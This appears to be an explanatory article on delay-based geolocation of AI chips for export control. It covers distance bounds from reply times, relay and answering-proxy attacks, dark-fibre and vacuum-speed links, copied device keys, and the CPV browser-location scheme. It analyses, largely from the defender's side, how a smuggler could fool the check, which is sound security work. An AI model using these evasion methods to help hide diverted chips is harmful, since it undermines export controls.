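# Relay and proxy attacks against delay-based geolocation of AI chips

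## How reply times limit where a chip can be

Delay-based geolocation checks where a computer is by timing its replies to messages from servers at known locations. Signals take time to travel, so a machine that replies quickly must be close by. In the last few years, researchers and US policymakers have proposed using the method on AI chips, the specialised processors (also called accelerators or GPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models. An owner who wants to hide a chip's location can try to defeat the check by putting another machine between the chip and the server to pass the messages along or answer them itself.

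The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a chip can change hands several times after a lawful sale. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought China computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that investigators tend to reconstruct a diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. Physical inspection can also fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment in which the accused allegedly set up non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China.

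A chip that could prove its own position would make such tricks harder. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rates delay-based checks as more robust than satellite positioning, video inspection or inventory software, but warns that they have significant shortcomings. A rudimentary prototype exists for the H100. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location verification on exported chips. Nvidia already makes specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States run its own location software, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

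### One check, step by step

The check starts from a landmark, a trusted server at a known position that sends challenges and times the replies. The landmark's recorded position must be correct. Alpay and Alpay (2026) collected timings to a rented chip from 169 public measurement devices in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. One device reported a round trip of under a millisecond, although its registered location was too far away for that to be physically possible. They attributed this to a wrong entry in the register and discarded the measurement.

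The landmark picks a fresh random number as the challenge, notes the time on its own clock and sends the number to the chip. The number must be unpredictable, because an owner who could guess it could collect the chip's answers in advance and store them on a machine near the landmark.

The challenge reaches the chip through the host, the server computer whose processor and network card connect the accelerator to the outside world. The chip then signs the challenge with its device key, a secret key that the manufacturer placed in it. Only a holder of that key can produce the signature, but the landmark can check it without knowing the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same exchange. Most accelerators cannot carry out a network exchange unaided, so the host's processor does it for them. The design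 document *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore requires that the host only pass on messages that the accelerator has signed, and that it never be able to copy or use the key.

When the reply arrives, the landmark checks the signature and reads its clock again. The elapsed time is the round-trip time. The chip's own clock plays no part, which is just as well, since the chip's owner might be able to alter it. The landmark then computes

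r = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The formula includes a factor of one half because the signal travels out and back. The result r is the distance bound, which is the greatest distance from the landmark at which anything could have produced the reply. Light travels about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round trip adds 100 km to the bound. In a vacuum, light travels about 300,000 km per second, so each millisecond adds 150 km.

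The chip takes time to sign its reply, packets queue at routers, and cables rarely run straight. These delays add to the round-trip time and make r larger than the true distance, never smaller. A landmark can therefore repeat the measurement, typically 20 times, and keep only the fastest result.

Assuming a faster signal makes the distance limit harder to beat but also larger. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that nobody can beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum. But the larger radius means that many chips in permitted places will fail to show that they are there. After some experiments with real network timings, IAPS guessed that this might happen in more than half of cases. The design document, a separate work with the same title, instead has landmarks time one another and fit a curve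 under which about 95% of the observed points fall, so that a given delay translates into a shorter distance. This gives smaller discs, but an unusually direct cable could beat the limit, because it is based on how networks usually behave.

### Two landmarks and their overlap

One measurement gives a disc on the map, centred on the landmark with radius r. A second landmark gives a second disc. If the same device answered both landmarks, it is somewhere in the overlap.

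If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 2.5 ms and to one in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, in 1.5 ms, then assuming signals travel at fibre speed, it is within 250 km of Singapore and 150 km of Kuala Lumpur. The two discs overlap in a lens about 100 km wide and 250 km long, mostly over the southern Malay Peninsula. China is well over a thousand kilometres away, so a verifier who only needs to rule out China can accept the chip on either reply alone. But the lens also reaches across the Strait of Malacca to the Indonesian side, so the two replies would not be enough to tell whether the chip was in Malaysia or Indonesia.

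How tightly reply times limit a chip's location depends heavily on having a landmark nearby. For a rented Nvidia B200, Alpay and Alpay measured a round trip of 0.79 ms from the closest landmark, which limits the chip to a disc of radius 79 km around that landmark. Combined with measurements from the other landmarks, this placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tested. For a machine in Sofia, measured from a sparser set of landmarks, the smallest disc had a radius of 3,168 km, and the timings could not rule out Reykjavik.

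### What fast and slow replies prove

A fast reply proves that something able to produce that reply from the challenge is within r of the landmark. It proves that the registered chip is within r only if nothing else could have produced the reply.

A slow reply does not reveal where the chip is. The chip might be far away or in the next building behind a congested router, or the host might have delayed the answer on purpose. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time one-sided evidence because a dishonest host can add delay but cannot make the signal travel faster than physics allows. Ordinary internet routing creates the same ambiguity even when the host is honest. IAPS cites average round trips of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is some nine times further from Seoul. At fibre speed, any round trip above 200 ms gives a radius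 of more than 20,000 km, which is enough to cover the whole Earth.

The safe rule is to accept a chip only if its disc, or the overlap of its discs, excludes all restricted territory. If the nearest restricted border is 600 km from the landmark, the reply has to arrive in under 6 ms at fibre speed. For anything slower, IAPS would have the verifier conclude only that a restricted location "cannot be ruled out". O'Gara and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators assume the worst. Regulators can do this without punishing anyone immediately, because a verifier can measure again over hours or days and send an inspector if the replies stay slow.

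Under this rule an owner gains nothing by adding delay, because delay enlarges the disc and makes acceptance less likely. However, every permitted site needs a landmark close enough for an honest chip to pass. IAPS thinks several dozen landmarks at most would be enough for the whole world, concentrated near restricted countries. The rule is harder to apply near borders. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdańsk could accept only replies that arrive within about 1 ms, and some honest chips will be too slow.

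### Why a best guess is easier to fool

Much of the older work on geolocation tried instead to estimate where a machine most probably was. It treated each delay as a rough measure of distance and looked for the point that best fitted all the measurements. This works tolerably when the machine's owner has no reason to interfere, but an owner who does interfere can manipulate the estimate.

In the Singapore example, suppose the host delays every reply to Kuala Lumpur by 4 ms but does not delay replies to Singapore. Kuala Lumpur now measures 5.5 ms, or 550 km, and Singapore still measures 250 km. The only point at exactly those two distances is in the sea 250 km south-east of Singapore, on the far side from Kuala Lumpur. A best-fit method would put the chip there. The real chip is within 150 km of Kuala Lumpur, so the estimate is wrong by at least 400 km.

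With discs the same trick achieves much less. The Kuala Lumpur disc swells until it contains the whole Singapore disc and adds no information, but the chip is still within 250 km of Singapore, and the verifier can still say so truthfully. (A verifier who reports the middle of the overlap as "the location" throws this advantage away, since the middle has just moved from Malaysia to Singapore.)

In *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010), Gill, Ganjali and colleagues studied this kind of interference. According to IAPS, their attacks moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection, and shorter moves were even harder to detect. This is a strong argument against using estimated positions to police smuggling, but a much weaker one against the acceptance rule, which doesn't need an estimate.

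### The two assumptions, and four ways around the check

The reasoning so far assumes that no signal travels faster than the speed in the formula and that only the real chip can answer the challenge. If the verifier uses fibre speed, an owner with a faster route or medium can break the first assumption. The second depends on keys and wiring, so a more accurate clock does not protect it.

Two kinds of intermediary can sit between a landmark and the chip. A relay forwards challenges and replies but holds no key and cannot answer by itself. An answering proxy replies in the chip's place, which it can do if it holds a usable key or if the timed exchange doesn't require one. An owner can build four arrangements from these.

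Suppose a chip's owner puts a relay in a permitted country and keeps the chip 2,000 km away in a restricted one. Signatures don't reveal this, because the relay passes on a genuine signature from the chip. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) traces the remedy to the cryptographers Brands and Chaum, who introduced timed challenges in 1994 to counter relay attacks, which threaten systems such as contactless payment cards and wireless car keys. With a timed challenge, the detour to the distant chip adds at least 20 ms to the reply at fibre speed. This increases the disc's radius by 2,000 km, and the chip fails the check. The relay could succeed only if its signals travelled faster than the check assumes.

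A relay can pass the check if the delay it adds fits within the verifier's tolerance, which is the gap between the slowest reply the verifier accepts and the fastest reply an honest chip can give. The verifier needs some tolerance because honest replies vary in speed, and too strict a limit would reject honest chips. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that each millisecond of tolerance allows about 100 km of fibre relay. The attack can work even when the signals obey the speed limit and the real chip answers, because the verifier accepts replies slow enough for their discs to reach into restricted territory. Steadier reply times, or a landmark closer to the chip, would let the verifier tighten the limit.

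If the landmark times a plain network ping, which needs no key, and the chip proves its identity in a separate, untimed message, a server in the permitted country can answer the ping while the chip signs from somewhere else. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, but they come from different machines. The check lacks binding, a guarantee that the timed reply and the proof of identity came from the same physical device. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) analyses a closely related attack in cloud computing, where an attacker coordinates several physical machines it owns to convince a verifier that a protected program is running in a trusted environment when it is not.

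O'Gara and colleagues observe that if an owner can read the device key out of a chip and load it into another machine, that machine can act as a proxy, answering every challenge from a permitted country. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes the same danger as a decoy that stays behind while the real chip moves. The proxy replies as quickly as a chip that is really there, and its signatures are valid, so a tighter time limit or a denser network of landmarks would not expose it. The verifier needs either a key that cannot leave the chip or a way to recognise the chip without relying on a key.

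## A relay in Tokyo for a chip in Shanghai

IAPS illustrated the acceptance rule with two imaginary chips and real network timings. In the first case, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in central Tokyo. The exercise assumes that Tokyo has no landmark, so the nearest one is in Osaka, about 400 km away. A message takes 4.665 ms one way between the two cities. At a fibre speed of 200 km per ms, the chip is therefore at most 933 km from Osaka. IAPS concluded that the chip could not plausibly be in China.

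In the second case, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the radius to 4,848 km. That disc covers most of China, so the verifier cannot rule China out and should investigate.

In the first result, the disc misses China by only a few dozen kilometres. The nearest part of China to Osaka, where China meets Russia and North Korea, is roughly 960 km away. The disc does reach North Korea, since the nearest part of its coast is less than 800 km from Osaka. IAPS sets this aside in a footnote because North Korea's internet connections are so poor that a chip there would be very unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 ms. That is probably right, but it depends on which cables North Korea has, not on the speed of light.

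### Where the 4.665 ms came from

A landmark that relies on its own clock measures round trips, so a one-way figure needs explanation. IAPS took its timings from WonderNetwork, whose servers around the world regularly ping one another. WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics* shows the average of 30 pings for each pair of cities. A ping normally measures a round trip, and WonderProxy's *A day in the life of the Internet*, from the same operator, describes the stored values as round-trip times. WonderProxy itself later corrected *Miles per Millisecond*, because the first version had compared round-trip times with one-way distances.

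IAPS most likely halved published round trips of 9.33 ms and 48.48 ms to get 4.665 ms and 24.24 ms, which would explain the third decimal place in 4.665. If 4.665 ms and 24.24 ms are instead the round trips themselves, the true radii of the discs are half as large, at about 466 km and 2,424 km. The verdicts stay the same, since the smaller disc still excludes China and the larger one still contains Shanghai. Treating 9.33 ms and 48.48 ms as the round trips is more cautious because it gives larger discs. Both figures are averages, so a landmark that kept only its fastest result would get somewhat smaller discs.

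### Adding the relay

Suppose the company installs only a relay in Tokyo and ships the chip to Shanghai. The Osaka landmark sends its challenge to the address in Tokyo. The relay forwards it to Shanghai, the chip signs it there, and the reply comes back through Tokyo. The signature is genuine, and the only address visible to the landmark is the one in Tokyo.

The challenge travels 400 km to Tokyo and another 1,760 km to Shanghai, and the reply covers the same 2,160 km. In fibre this takes at least 4,320 km ÷ 200 km/ms = 21.6 ms. This estimate favours the owner because it assumes perfectly straight cables and allows no time for the relay to forward or the chip to sign. An honest chip in Tokyo replies in 9.33 ms, even with the usual internet delays. From the 21.6 ms delay, the landmark calculates a disc with a radius of 2,160 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, well inside that disc,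 and the chip fails the check.

| Route from the Osaka landmark | Length one way | Fastest round trip in fibre | Fastest round trip at vacuum speed | Average on the ordinary internet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To a chip in Tokyo | 400 km | 4.0 ms | 2.7 ms | 9.33 ms |
| Straight to a chip in Shanghai | 1,360 km | 13.6 ms | 9.1 ms | 48.48 ms |
| Through Tokyo to a chip in Shanghai | 2,160 km | 21.6 ms | 14.4 ms | – |

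No other position for the relay would have made the disc miss Shanghai. Let L be the landmark, P the relay and C the chip, and let d(X,Y) be the length of the shortest route between two places. Going from L to P and then on to C is one way of getting from L to C, and it cannot be shorter than the shortest way. So

d(L,P) + d(P,C) ≥ d(L,C)

This is the triangle inequality. If no signal travels faster than v, the round-trip time T must satisfy

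T ≥ 2 × [d(L,P) + d(P,C)] ÷ v ≥ 2 × d(L,C) ÷ v

The distance bound is r = ½ × T × v. Substituting the smallest possible T gives r ≥ d(L,C), so the disc always contains the chip. A chain of several relays only adds corners to the route, and the same argument applies to each one.

A relay on the direct line between landmark and chip adds no distance. A relay in Osaka, near the landmark, would add almost none, and the fastest reply in fibre would take 13.6 ms instead of 21.6 ms. A verifier should therefore base its time limit on the distance to restricted territory, regardless of where a relay might be. From Osaka, a limit of about 9.6 ms at fibre speed excludes all of China, and the honest reply from Tokyo just meets it.

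The proof works only if the chip in Shanghai answers the challenge itself. If a machine in Tokyo held a copy of the device key, the challenge would not need to leave Japan and the reply could arrive in 9.33 ms. Relayed replies in this example also take much longer than honest ones, but random variation in honest replies could hide a much shorter relay.

IAPS suggests recording a chip's usual reply time when its owner first installs it and looking for sudden changes later. A chip that moved from Tokyo to Shanghai behind a relay would take at least 17.6 ms longer to reply than before. A new internet provider could cause a similar jump, so the change would justify little more than asking the owner about it. This method would also miss a chip that went to Shanghai before anyone had measured it.

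### The shortest possible route and the ordinary one

A relayed reply can't arrive sooner than the fastest reply that physics allows from the chip's real position, but it can arrive sooner than the same chip's reply over the ordinary internet. People often defend delay-based location checks by saying that forwarding can only add delay, which is guaranteed only in the first comparison.

The ordinary round trip between Osaka and Shanghai takes 48.48 ms, about three and a half times the minimum for fibre. If the owner has a private, perfectly straight fibre between Tokyo and Shanghai, the round trip through Tokyo takes about 26.9 ms, of which 9.33 ms is over the public internet between the landmark and Tokyo and 17.6 ms is over the private fibre. The signal travels 800 km further in each direction but arrives more than 21 ms sooner. The disc's radius shrinks from 4,848 km to about 2,690 km.

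Shanghai is still inside, as the triangle inequality guarantees, but the relay makes the chip look much closer to Osaka than it did without one.

Many internet routes leave room for such an improvement. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that might go through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km when the direct distance is about 7,500 km. Business arrangements between networks can affect a route more than geography does. WonderProxy once measured about 175 ms between Baltimore and New York, which are 171 miles apart, because its provider in Baltimore sent the traffic through Paris.

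*Where's the fastest place to put my server?*, a blog post that uses WonderNetwork's figures from November 2020, compares round trips from London to 22 large cities with the time light would need in a vacuum. New York took 1.9 times the minimum and Seoul 4.5 times. Light takes 1.5 times as long in fibre, so against the minimum for fibre the range is roughly 1.3 to 3. One outlier is Hong Kong to Shenzhen, which took 140 ms over 50 km, a distance that light in fibre could cover and return in half a millisecond. The post rates the data as medium to poor, and the figures are a snapshot, so that delay may have been a temporary fault.

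A landmark can remove most queueing delay by repeating a measurement and keeping the fastest result, but the delay from indirect cable routes remains. In October 2026 a network operator sent 50 probes between Taipei and Tokyo. Hatsnet's *Taipei, Taiwan → Tokyo, Japan RTT* reports an average of 32.2 ms and a fastest reply of 30.91 ms, against a minimum for fibre of 20.58 ms.

This affects a verifier who uses ordinary internet delays as the standard, but not one who converts time to distance at full fibre speed, because that conversion already assumes a perfect route. Suppose traffic measured from landmarks around East Asia rarely exceeds half of fibre speed, so the verifier counts each millisecond of round trip as 50 km instead of 100 km. An honest reply from Tokyo then gives a disc with a radius of 467 km. A reply from Shanghai through Tokyo, over the best possible fibre, takes 21.6 ms and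 gives a radius of 1,080 km, which excludes Shanghai, where the chip actually is. With the relay in Osaka, the reply takes 13.6 ms and the radius is 680 km, which excludes all of China.

The 95% curve in the design document is a more careful version of this calibration, but about one in 20 measurements between landmarks at known positions would still fall above it. In those cases, the traffic travelled further than the curve allows for the measured delay. An owner who buys a good private line is trying to get the chip's measurements above the curve too.

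### Private lines

Gondree and Peterson acknowledged this weakness in a 2013 paper on locating data in the cloud. They assumed that no private network "of significantly better quality than the Internet" connects the remote sites, and said that delay-based geolocation in general, including their own work, needs this assumption. They admitted that a provider could undermine it by renting dark fibre (spare optical fibre in existing cables). IAPS, which quotes the passage, found that most authors rely on the same assumption without mentioning it.

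The assumption was more reasonable in its original setting. Many of these methods were meant to catch cloud companies that quietly moved customers' data abroad to save money, and such companies have little reason to lease an expensive line. Someone running a large cluster of smuggled chips has much more at stake.

IAPS estimated that a single strand of dark fibre would cost between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month, or roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk. These are rough guesses, and a line under the East China Sea could be priced quite differently. But challenges and replies are tiny, so they could share a line that the owner already leases for something else, at negligible extra cost.

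*GeoFINDR* (2025), a method for checking where a cloud company runs a customer's virtual machine, drops the assumption. In its threat model, the dishonest company has dark fibre and the best available hardware. It instead assumes, among other things, that delays between two internet machines vary little over time, and that two similar machines on the same network get the same round-trip time when they ping a third. These assumptions give the verifier something to compare a reply with, but they do not limit how fast a signal can travel, so a hard bound on distance still has to come from physics.

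Light travels no faster through dark fibre than through public fibre, so leasing a private strand reduces delay only by avoiding detours, routers and queues. A verifier who assumes that signals travel at the full 200,000 km per second has already allowed for the best dark fibre anyone could lease, and the 9.6 ms limit from Osaka still holds.

### Links that are faster than glass

Some links carry signals faster than ordinary fibre. Hollow-core fibre guides light through a channel of air or gas instead of glass, so the signal travels at close to the speed of light in a vacuum. Radio and laser beams sent through the air or between satellites are about as fast.

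A signal on such a link covers 300 km in the time the fibre-speed formula allows for 200 km, so the landmark calculates a radius two-thirds of the route's real length. For the relay in Tokyo, that is two-thirds of 2,160 km, or 1,440 km. Shanghai is still inside that radius, though only by about 80 km, because the detour cancels the whole advantage of the faster link.

A relay in Osaka with a direct link to Shanghai would work better, because the reply could arrive after 9.07 ms, slightly sooner than the honest reply from Tokyo. The landmark would calculate a distance of 907 km and wrongly exclude all of China. In general, a vacuum-speed link can keep the chip outside a disc calculated at fibre speed only if the route is less than 1.5 times the direct distance.

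The owner in this example would have about half a millisecond to spare before reaching the 9.6 ms limit. That margin would have to cover signing the challenge, switching between fibre and radio or laser at each end, and any bend in the route. A satellite signal must also travel to orbit and back, which matters a lot over a distance as short as Osaka to Shanghai. IAPS expects such links to take far more effort than dark fibre, and thinks the delay from switching between media might make them unworkable.

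IAPS also hopes that traceroutes, which list the routers along a path, and internet providers' records would expose an unusual route. A traceroute probably would not help much here, because it would show an ordinary path to the relay but not the private link behind it. Records from the company leasing out the link look more promising, if it will share them with the verifier.

### A safer speed or a closer landmark

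A verifier can rule out every such link by calculating distances with the speed of light in a vacuum, but this makes the radius of every disc 50% larger. The honest 9.33 ms reply from Tokyo then gives a radius of about 1,400 km, which just reaches Shanghai and covers much of north-eastern China.

A landmark in Osaka could rule out Shanghai at vacuum speed only if the reply arrived within 9.07 ms. The honest chip's reply arrives about a quarter of a millisecond too late. Ruling out all of China would require a reply within about 6.4 ms, and the honest chip misses that limit by nearly 3 ms. IAPS's estimate that a vacuum-speed rule could fail honest chips more than half the time is therefore plausible when landmarks are a few hundred kilometres away, although the true rate would depend heavily on where the landmarks were.

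Moving the landmark to Tokyo removes most of the difficulty. Shanghai is 1,760 km from Tokyo, so a reply from there takes at least 11.7 ms, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply from anywhere in China takes at least about 7 ms. No relay or cable can shorten these times. A chip in the same city as the landmark should be able to answer much faster. If distances are calculated at vacuum speed, the 79 km disc that Alpay and Alpay obtained for their B200 would grow to only about 119 km. They had no landmark as close to the older Nvidia V100 they measured, and its tightest disc would grow from 298 km to 447 km.

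A close landmark is most useful if the verifier knows where the chip is supposed to be, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry of chip locations and dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries. With a registry, the verifier knows to measure this chip from Tokyo and to expect an answer within a millisecond or two. To pass this check, an owner in Shanghai would need chips registered much closer to Shanghai, and relatively few permitted places are that close.

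A landmark network seems affordable. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with the profits of the large chipmakers. But more landmarks give an attacker more targets. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift an estimated position by about 700 km. The acceptance rule could be even more sensitive to compromised landmarks, because one falsely short reading is enough to clear a chip. A verifier could reduce this risk by requiring two or three independent landmarks to agree.

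Near a border, the delay limit is tight even for a landmark in the right city. For a landmark in Gdańsk, the limit drops from about 1 ms to 0.67 ms if signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

### Whether proxies defeat the check

Public arguments about chip tracking often reduce all of this to whether an owner can get around the check with a proxy. Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist writing against the Chip Security Act, argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that proxy networks can reroute simple geolocation pings "with relative ease". The design document, by contrast, states that proxies and VPNs (services that forward a user's traffic through another address) "cannot defeat" the system, because they usually add delay and so widen the area where the chip might be.

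Hoefer is right that rerouting traffic through a machine in Tokyo is easy, and doing so would fool any system that judged location by internet address. But the article does not discuss timing, which exposes the relay. The Shanghai chip can sign the challenge and return a valid reply, but not within 9.6 ms over any fibre, public or private. Hoefer also points out that an owner can disable the pings altogether. That is true of any check that needs the owner's cooperation, but a chip whose owner blocks the challenge is never accepted.

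The design document is right about the physics of forwarding, provided that the verifier converts delay to distance using a speed that no link can exceed. Its own proposal instead calibrates distances on ordinary internet delays, which a relay with a good private line can beat. The design document concedes that dark fibre and satellite links could make a chip look closer, but argues that such attacks need significant resources and specialist knowledge and risk detection by other checks. This is a fair answer for a small smuggler, but a weaker one for a government or a large company that already leases private lines. The document's claim also covers only proxies that forward the challenge, and a proxy that can answer by itself avoids the delay that forwarding adds.

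The document makes the same claim about delays that an owner adds on purpose. The claim holds under the acceptance rule, but the document also proposes estimating a probable region by triangulation, which is vulnerable to the kind of distortion Gill and colleagues studied.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "ping", which covers both signed and unsigned messages. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes Scott Best of Rambus, a company that designs security hardware for chips, on a version in which the chip times its own pings to well-known servers. An owner with a private data centre could set up impostors of those servers next to the chip, which would then calculate that it was 5 ms from a Google server when it was nowhere near one. Best would authenticate the network traffic so that the chip accepts timings only from the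 real servers. When the landmark does the timing, the chip's replies need authenticating instead. Hoefer's objection would succeed against unsigned pings, because a server in Tokyo could answer them without contacting the chip.

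## Detecting proxies on the open internet: Client Presence Verification

A streaming service may hold the rights to a film in only one country, and a viewer elsewhere can connect through a VPN server in that country. If the service pings the viewer's apparent internet address, the VPN server can answer because the ping is unsigned, and the viewer seems to be in the right place. Client Presence Verification (CPV) times the viewer's web browser instead. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, of Carleton University, introduced it in *Location Verification on the Internet* (2014) and described it more fully in *CPV* (2015), about a decade before the current proposals for timing AI chips.

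*Internet Location Verification* (Abdou, 2015) demonstrated another weakness of pings. Common ping programs write the sending time into the message and read it back from the reply, so the machine at the other end can change the time to seem closer than it is. The machine can also guess when the next ping is due and answer early. With these tricks, it could make some geolocation methods place it as close as 100 km to a false position of its choice. The remedy is to keep the sending time at the landmark and put something unpredictable in each message, as a signed challenge to a chip already does.

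### Timing a browser from three sides

CPV checks a claimed location rather than finding the true one. The website picks three landmark servers, A, B and C (which the inventors call verifiers), that form a roughly equilateral triangle around the client's claimed location. The landmarks synchronize their clocks to about a millisecond. The client's browser connects to all three and runs a script from the website, so the user installs nothing.

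Landmark A signs the current time and sends it to the client's browser, which must forward it immediately to landmarks B and C. B subtracts A's time from the time on its own clock to get the delay from A through the client to B. C does the same, and then B and C take their turns as senders. A round produces six such delays, two for each pair of landmarks. The browser also returns each message to its sender, which gives three ordinary round-trip times, and none of these measurements uses the client's clock.

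Measuring only round trips would be simpler but less accurate, because half a round-trip time is the average of two one-way delays that can differ a lot. Two of the landmarks that Abdou and colleagues used, about 950 km apart, had a median delay of 30 ms one way and 16 ms the other. Among 80 pairs, the faster direction took less than three-quarters as long as the slower one in 55% of cases, and less than half as long in 13%. The distance is the same both ways, so the slower direction must include more congestion or a longer detour, which makes the faster direction the better guide to distance.

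The landmarks can't measure the faster direction to the client directly, because they can't trust the client's clock. They estimate it with a method called minimum pairs. For each pair of landmarks, they keep the smaller of the two delays through the client. If a, b and c are the shorter one-way delays between the client and each landmark, then

a + b = smaller of (A to B, B to A)

a + c = smaller of (A to C, C to A)

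b + c = smaller of (B to C, C to B)

The three equations have three unknowns and one solution. Suppose a message takes 10 ms from A to the client but 20 ms back, while B is 12 ms away in both directions and C is 11 ms away in both directions. The smaller sums are 22 ms for A and B, 21 ms for A and C, and 23 ms for B and C. Solving the equations gives a = 10, b = 12 and c = 11, which matches the smaller one-way delay for each verifier. Halving the round-trip time to A would have given 15 ms instead of 10 ms.

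The method is not always this accurate. If the routes back to A and B both have the 10 ms detour, and every other leg takes 10 ms, the estimates are 15, 15 and 5 ms. The estimate for C is half the true delay, even though nobody has cheated. A slow route can only make a distance bound too large, so a single estimate from this method is not a distance bound.

A dishonest client can cause the same error by delaying some of the messages. In an example from Abdou and colleagues, sums of 7, 8 and 9 ms give delays of 3, 4 and 5 ms, but raising the last sum to 13 ms reduces the first delay to 1 ms. They defend the method by pointing out that a client can lengthen the sums but never shorten them. They proved that a point outside a triangle cannot appear to be inside it unless at least one sum gets smaller. The proof is about points on a flat plane, so it applies to the internet only as far as delays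 behave like distances.

### The area test

Client Presence Verification then treats the delays as lengths. The delays between the landmarks give the sides of one large triangle, and each pair of landmarks also forms a triangle with the client. The areas of these three triangles add up to the area of the large one if the client is inside it, and to more if the client is outside.

Suppose the landmarks are 20 ms from one another and an honest client in the middle is about 11.5 ms from each. The large triangle has an area of about 173 square units, and the three smaller ones add up to about the same. Now suppose the machine in the middle is a VPN server and the client is 3.5 ms beyond it, or 700 km in fibre. Each delay becomes 15 ms and the smaller areas add up to about 335, so the client fails.

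Real delays never fit this neatly, so the test allows some excess area. A round also fails if any landmark is further from the client than from another landmark, because a very distant client can produce long, thin triangles with little area. If the estimated lengths can't form triangles, the landmarks try again using half the round-trip times. If that also fails, the round counts against the client. After many rounds, the landmarks accept the client if a large enough share has passed.

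Comparing delays only with one another helps when a whole region is congested, because all the triangles stretch together. But it makes ordinary internet delays the standard, so a client with an unusually fast private line to a relay could gain the same advantage as the chip owner in Shanghai.

### What the experiment measured

Abdou and colleagues tested CPV in April 2013 on 80 machines in the United States and Canada that were part of PlanetLab, a network for internet research. They drew 34 triangles, ranging from about the size of Maryland to about the size of Spain. For each triangle, the other machines all claimed to be at its centre. The researchers counted the 146 claims from machines inside the triangle as honest and the 2,301 from machines outside it as false. Half of the false claims came from machines within 700 km of the triangle.

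| Rounds | Honest clients rejected, all 146 | False claims accepted | Honest clients rejected, without those near an edge | False claims accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 21% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 600 | 13% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The last two columns leave out honest clients whose distance from the nearest side of the triangle was less than a tenth of that side's length. Removing them allows a stricter tolerance, so fewer false claims also pass. A website could get the same benefit by choosing triangles whose sides are far from the claimed location.

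These are good results, but they come from a small sample. Abdou reports 49 honest clients away from the edges, so a 2% rejection rate is a single machine. The researchers also picked the best tolerance and pass mark for each triangle knowing which clients were honest, and each triangle had only about four honest clients even before those near the edges were excluded. The error rates show how well CPV could separate these particular machines, and probably understate the errors on new ones.

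CPV detected false claims more reliably when they were farther from the client's true location. It rejected 97% of the 1,803 false claims that were more than 200 km from the truth, and it could sometimes detect false claims at much shorter distances. One client less than 50 km outside a triangle passed only 20% of its rounds, compared with 84% for an honest client inside.

The one-way estimates helped most when there was little time to measure. With ten rounds and no clients near the edges, half round trips alone rejected 24% of honest clients, minimum pairs alone rejected 10%, and the two together rejected 4.1%. After 600 rounds, all three versions rejected 2%, although half round trips still accepted slightly more false claims (1.7% against 1.0%). A regulator can time a chip for days, rather than the seconds available to a website, and so would lose little accuracy by using the simpler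 round-trip measurement.

Wi-Fi made the test less reliable. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) reports 4% false rejections and 2% false acceptances after adding modelled Wi-Fi delays to the honest clients' measurements. AI chips in data centres have wired connections, but anything else that makes honest response times vary more would also make the test less reliable.

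### Helpers that run the test themselves

All 2,301 false claimants in the experiment lied about their locations but exchanged messages with the landmarks directly, without a proxy. The 1% figure therefore does not measure the error rate of proxy detection, although catching people behind proxies was a main purpose of CPV.

For ordinary proxies, Abdou and colleagues relied on the argument that a commercial VPN passes on browser traffic without looking inside it, so the landmarks' messages travel all the way to the client and back, and the extra distance adds to the delays. The same reasoning applied to the relay in Tokyo, and it should hold for most VPN users.

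CPV fails if someone builds a helper to defeat it. A machine inside the triangle could pick the landmarks' messages out of the client's traffic and forward them itself. It would not need any secret, because the landmarks sign the messages and the client only has to pass them on. The helper would be an answering proxy, and CPV would accept its location as the client's.

Abdou proposed attaching to each message a small computing puzzle that the client must solve before forwarding it. If the helper sends the puzzles on to its customers, the added delay exposes the relaying. If it solves them itself, its workload grows with each customer. In Abdou's queueing model, a helper with k processor cores, each g times as fast as a client's, can't keep up once it serves kg/b customers, where b is the fraction of time a client spends solving puzzles. If that fraction is a tenth, a helper with 64 cores,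 each as fast as a client's, reaches its limit at 640 customers.

Abdou also simulated a network of 100 machines in which the helper forwarded the puzzles. The website wrongly accepted 2% of the clients behind the helper and rejected no honest ones when it overestimated the expected delay by 3% to 10%. There was no test with a real helper, and the public demonstration that Abdou and van Oorschot describe did not include puzzles.

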